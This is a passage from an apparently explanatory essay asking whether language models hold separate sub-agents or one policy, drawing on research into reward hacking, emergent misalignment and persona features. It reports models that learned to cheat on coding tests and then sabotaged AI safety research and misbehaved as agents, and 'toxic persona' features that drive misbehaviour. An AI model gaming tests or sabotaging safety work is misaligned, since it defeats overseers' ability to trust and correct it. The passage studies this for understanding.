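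The model's individual answers can vary even if the utilities fit well, because averaging over repeated answers removes much of the variation. Suppose a third outcome is added to the kayak and the parrot, with an average utility of −0.2 and the same variance. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the parrot 73% of the time, the parrot over the third outcome 73% of the time, and the kayak over the third outcome 88% of the time. Even if the model's choices match these probabilities exactly, asking each question once will produce a cycle about 13% of the time.

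The tasks also differ in length. A preference question needs a one-letter reply, whereas a programming task may need dozens of actions. If each of 20 actions independently goes as intended 98% of the time, all 20 will go as intended only 67% of the time. Small variations that hardly affect a choice between two outcomes can therefore cause a long task to fail.

### Good behaviour in conversation only

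The other possible sign of division is a tendency that appears in some contexts but not others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what happens when a model learns to cheat. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where a solution could earn full marks without working. They had first given the model information about this kind of cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover it unaided.

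After the model learned to cheat on the programming tasks, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging AI safety research, although training had rewarded it only for passing the tasks. Safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. More varied safety training worked better. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour didn't spread beyond the programming tasks.

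Shard theory predicts something like this, because training should reconcile two tendencies only where both are active, and safety training in conversations may seldom activate what the model learned while programming. But a single policy would behave the same way if what it learned from safety training in conversations didn't carry over to other work. Similarly, after extinction, a rat's fear that has disappeared in one box can return in another. We can't tell from the context-dependence in either case whether there is a second agent.

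The effect of presenting cheating as acceptable is more informative because the model learned to cheat either way, so the cheating itself can't explain the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that rewarding a model for forbidden cheating makes it more likely to act like a character who breaks rules, whereas permitted cheating doesn't suggest such a character.

### Characters learned from text

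Researchers have found traces of such characters inside models. Further training on a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning, can make a model misbehave widely even when the examples cover only one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, connects this to "persona" features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with a kind of character. The researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening one feature, which they called a "toxic persona". The same kind of misbehaviour arose when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning.

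Reward or fine-tuning probably doesn't create these characters from nothing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training dataset for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

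*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns before training any model to misbehave, and compared them with random patterns as a control. This makes it less likely that the patterns are only a by-product of the misbehaviour. It also fits the idea that later training brings out a character the model could already write.

A character learned this way can be easy to suppress. The OpenAI researchers reversed the misbehaviour by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even when the data was unrelated to safety. But in Anthropic's experiment, chat-like safety training did not remove the misbehaviour in other settings, so a fix that works in one setting still needs testing in others.

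### Arguments inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some of it reads like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the working of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from 2025, on 8,262 problems. They used another language model to look for questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. After accounting for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

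Kim and colleagues then tested what reward does. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from 2024 that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on a number puzzle. In one such puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a correct answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward depended almost entirely on accuracy:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

The model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between perspectives also became more common, although the researchers rewarded neither. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation between perspectives hardly increased, so the reward did not teach the model to combine them.

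The conversational style seems to help. The same model reached 38% accuracy by step 40 when the researchers had first fine-tuned it on dialogues, compared with 28% when they had first fine-tuned it on monologues about the same problems. In a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, strengthening a feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" raised accuracy on the puzzle from 27% to 55%. Weakening it reduced accuracy only to 24%.

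It is less clear that the working contains several voices. By step 120, the small model was writing "we", and the judging model identified two personas, one methodical and one exploratory. But people often write "we" in mathematics even when they are working alone. Kim and colleagues checked the judging model on transcripts of real debates, where it estimated the number of speakers fairly well. Those transcripts all had several speakers, so the check doesn't show how often the judging model would find several speakers in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

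### One policy or several agents

The inner voices fail the first of the four tests for a sub-agent, which requires a separate standard of success. They disagree about how to solve the puzzle, but they all earn the same reward for the correct answer. A voice that says a sum is wrong doesn't gain if the model fails. At most, the voices are modules that help the model search, like options that make different mistakes.

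A persona is a better candidate for a sub-agent. A villainous character can have a standard that differs from the reward, and the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's model persisted through safety training, at least outside conversation. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a persona by changing a small part of the network's activity. But misbehaving in many ways doesn't show that a persona is pursuing a single aim. To show that, it would have to keep looking for new routes to a particular result after researchers blocked the old ones.

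The removal test is also hard to interpret because a helpful assistant and a villain written by the same model use the same vocabulary, knowledge and ability to plan. Suppressing the villain's feature may change what the network uses these abilities for, without removing a planner that belonged to the villain. This fits one policy conditioned on context better than several agents. Under Lee, Kondor and Ngo's theory, we could still describe the model as a group of characters, but that wouldn't show that the characters are separate inside the network.

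None of these experiments trained one model towards two goals in different settings and then made the goals conflict. Researchers could, for example, reward a model for brief answers in customer chats and for thorough checking in code reviews, then ask it to review code in a customer chat. A single policy might compromise or follow whichever setting the request resembled more. A sub-agent for thoroughness should respond to a limit on answer length by finding another way to be thorough, such as attaching a separate file, even when that lowered the model's total reward. If researchers then damaged the model's planning ability in chats, a sub-agent with its own planner should still plan well.
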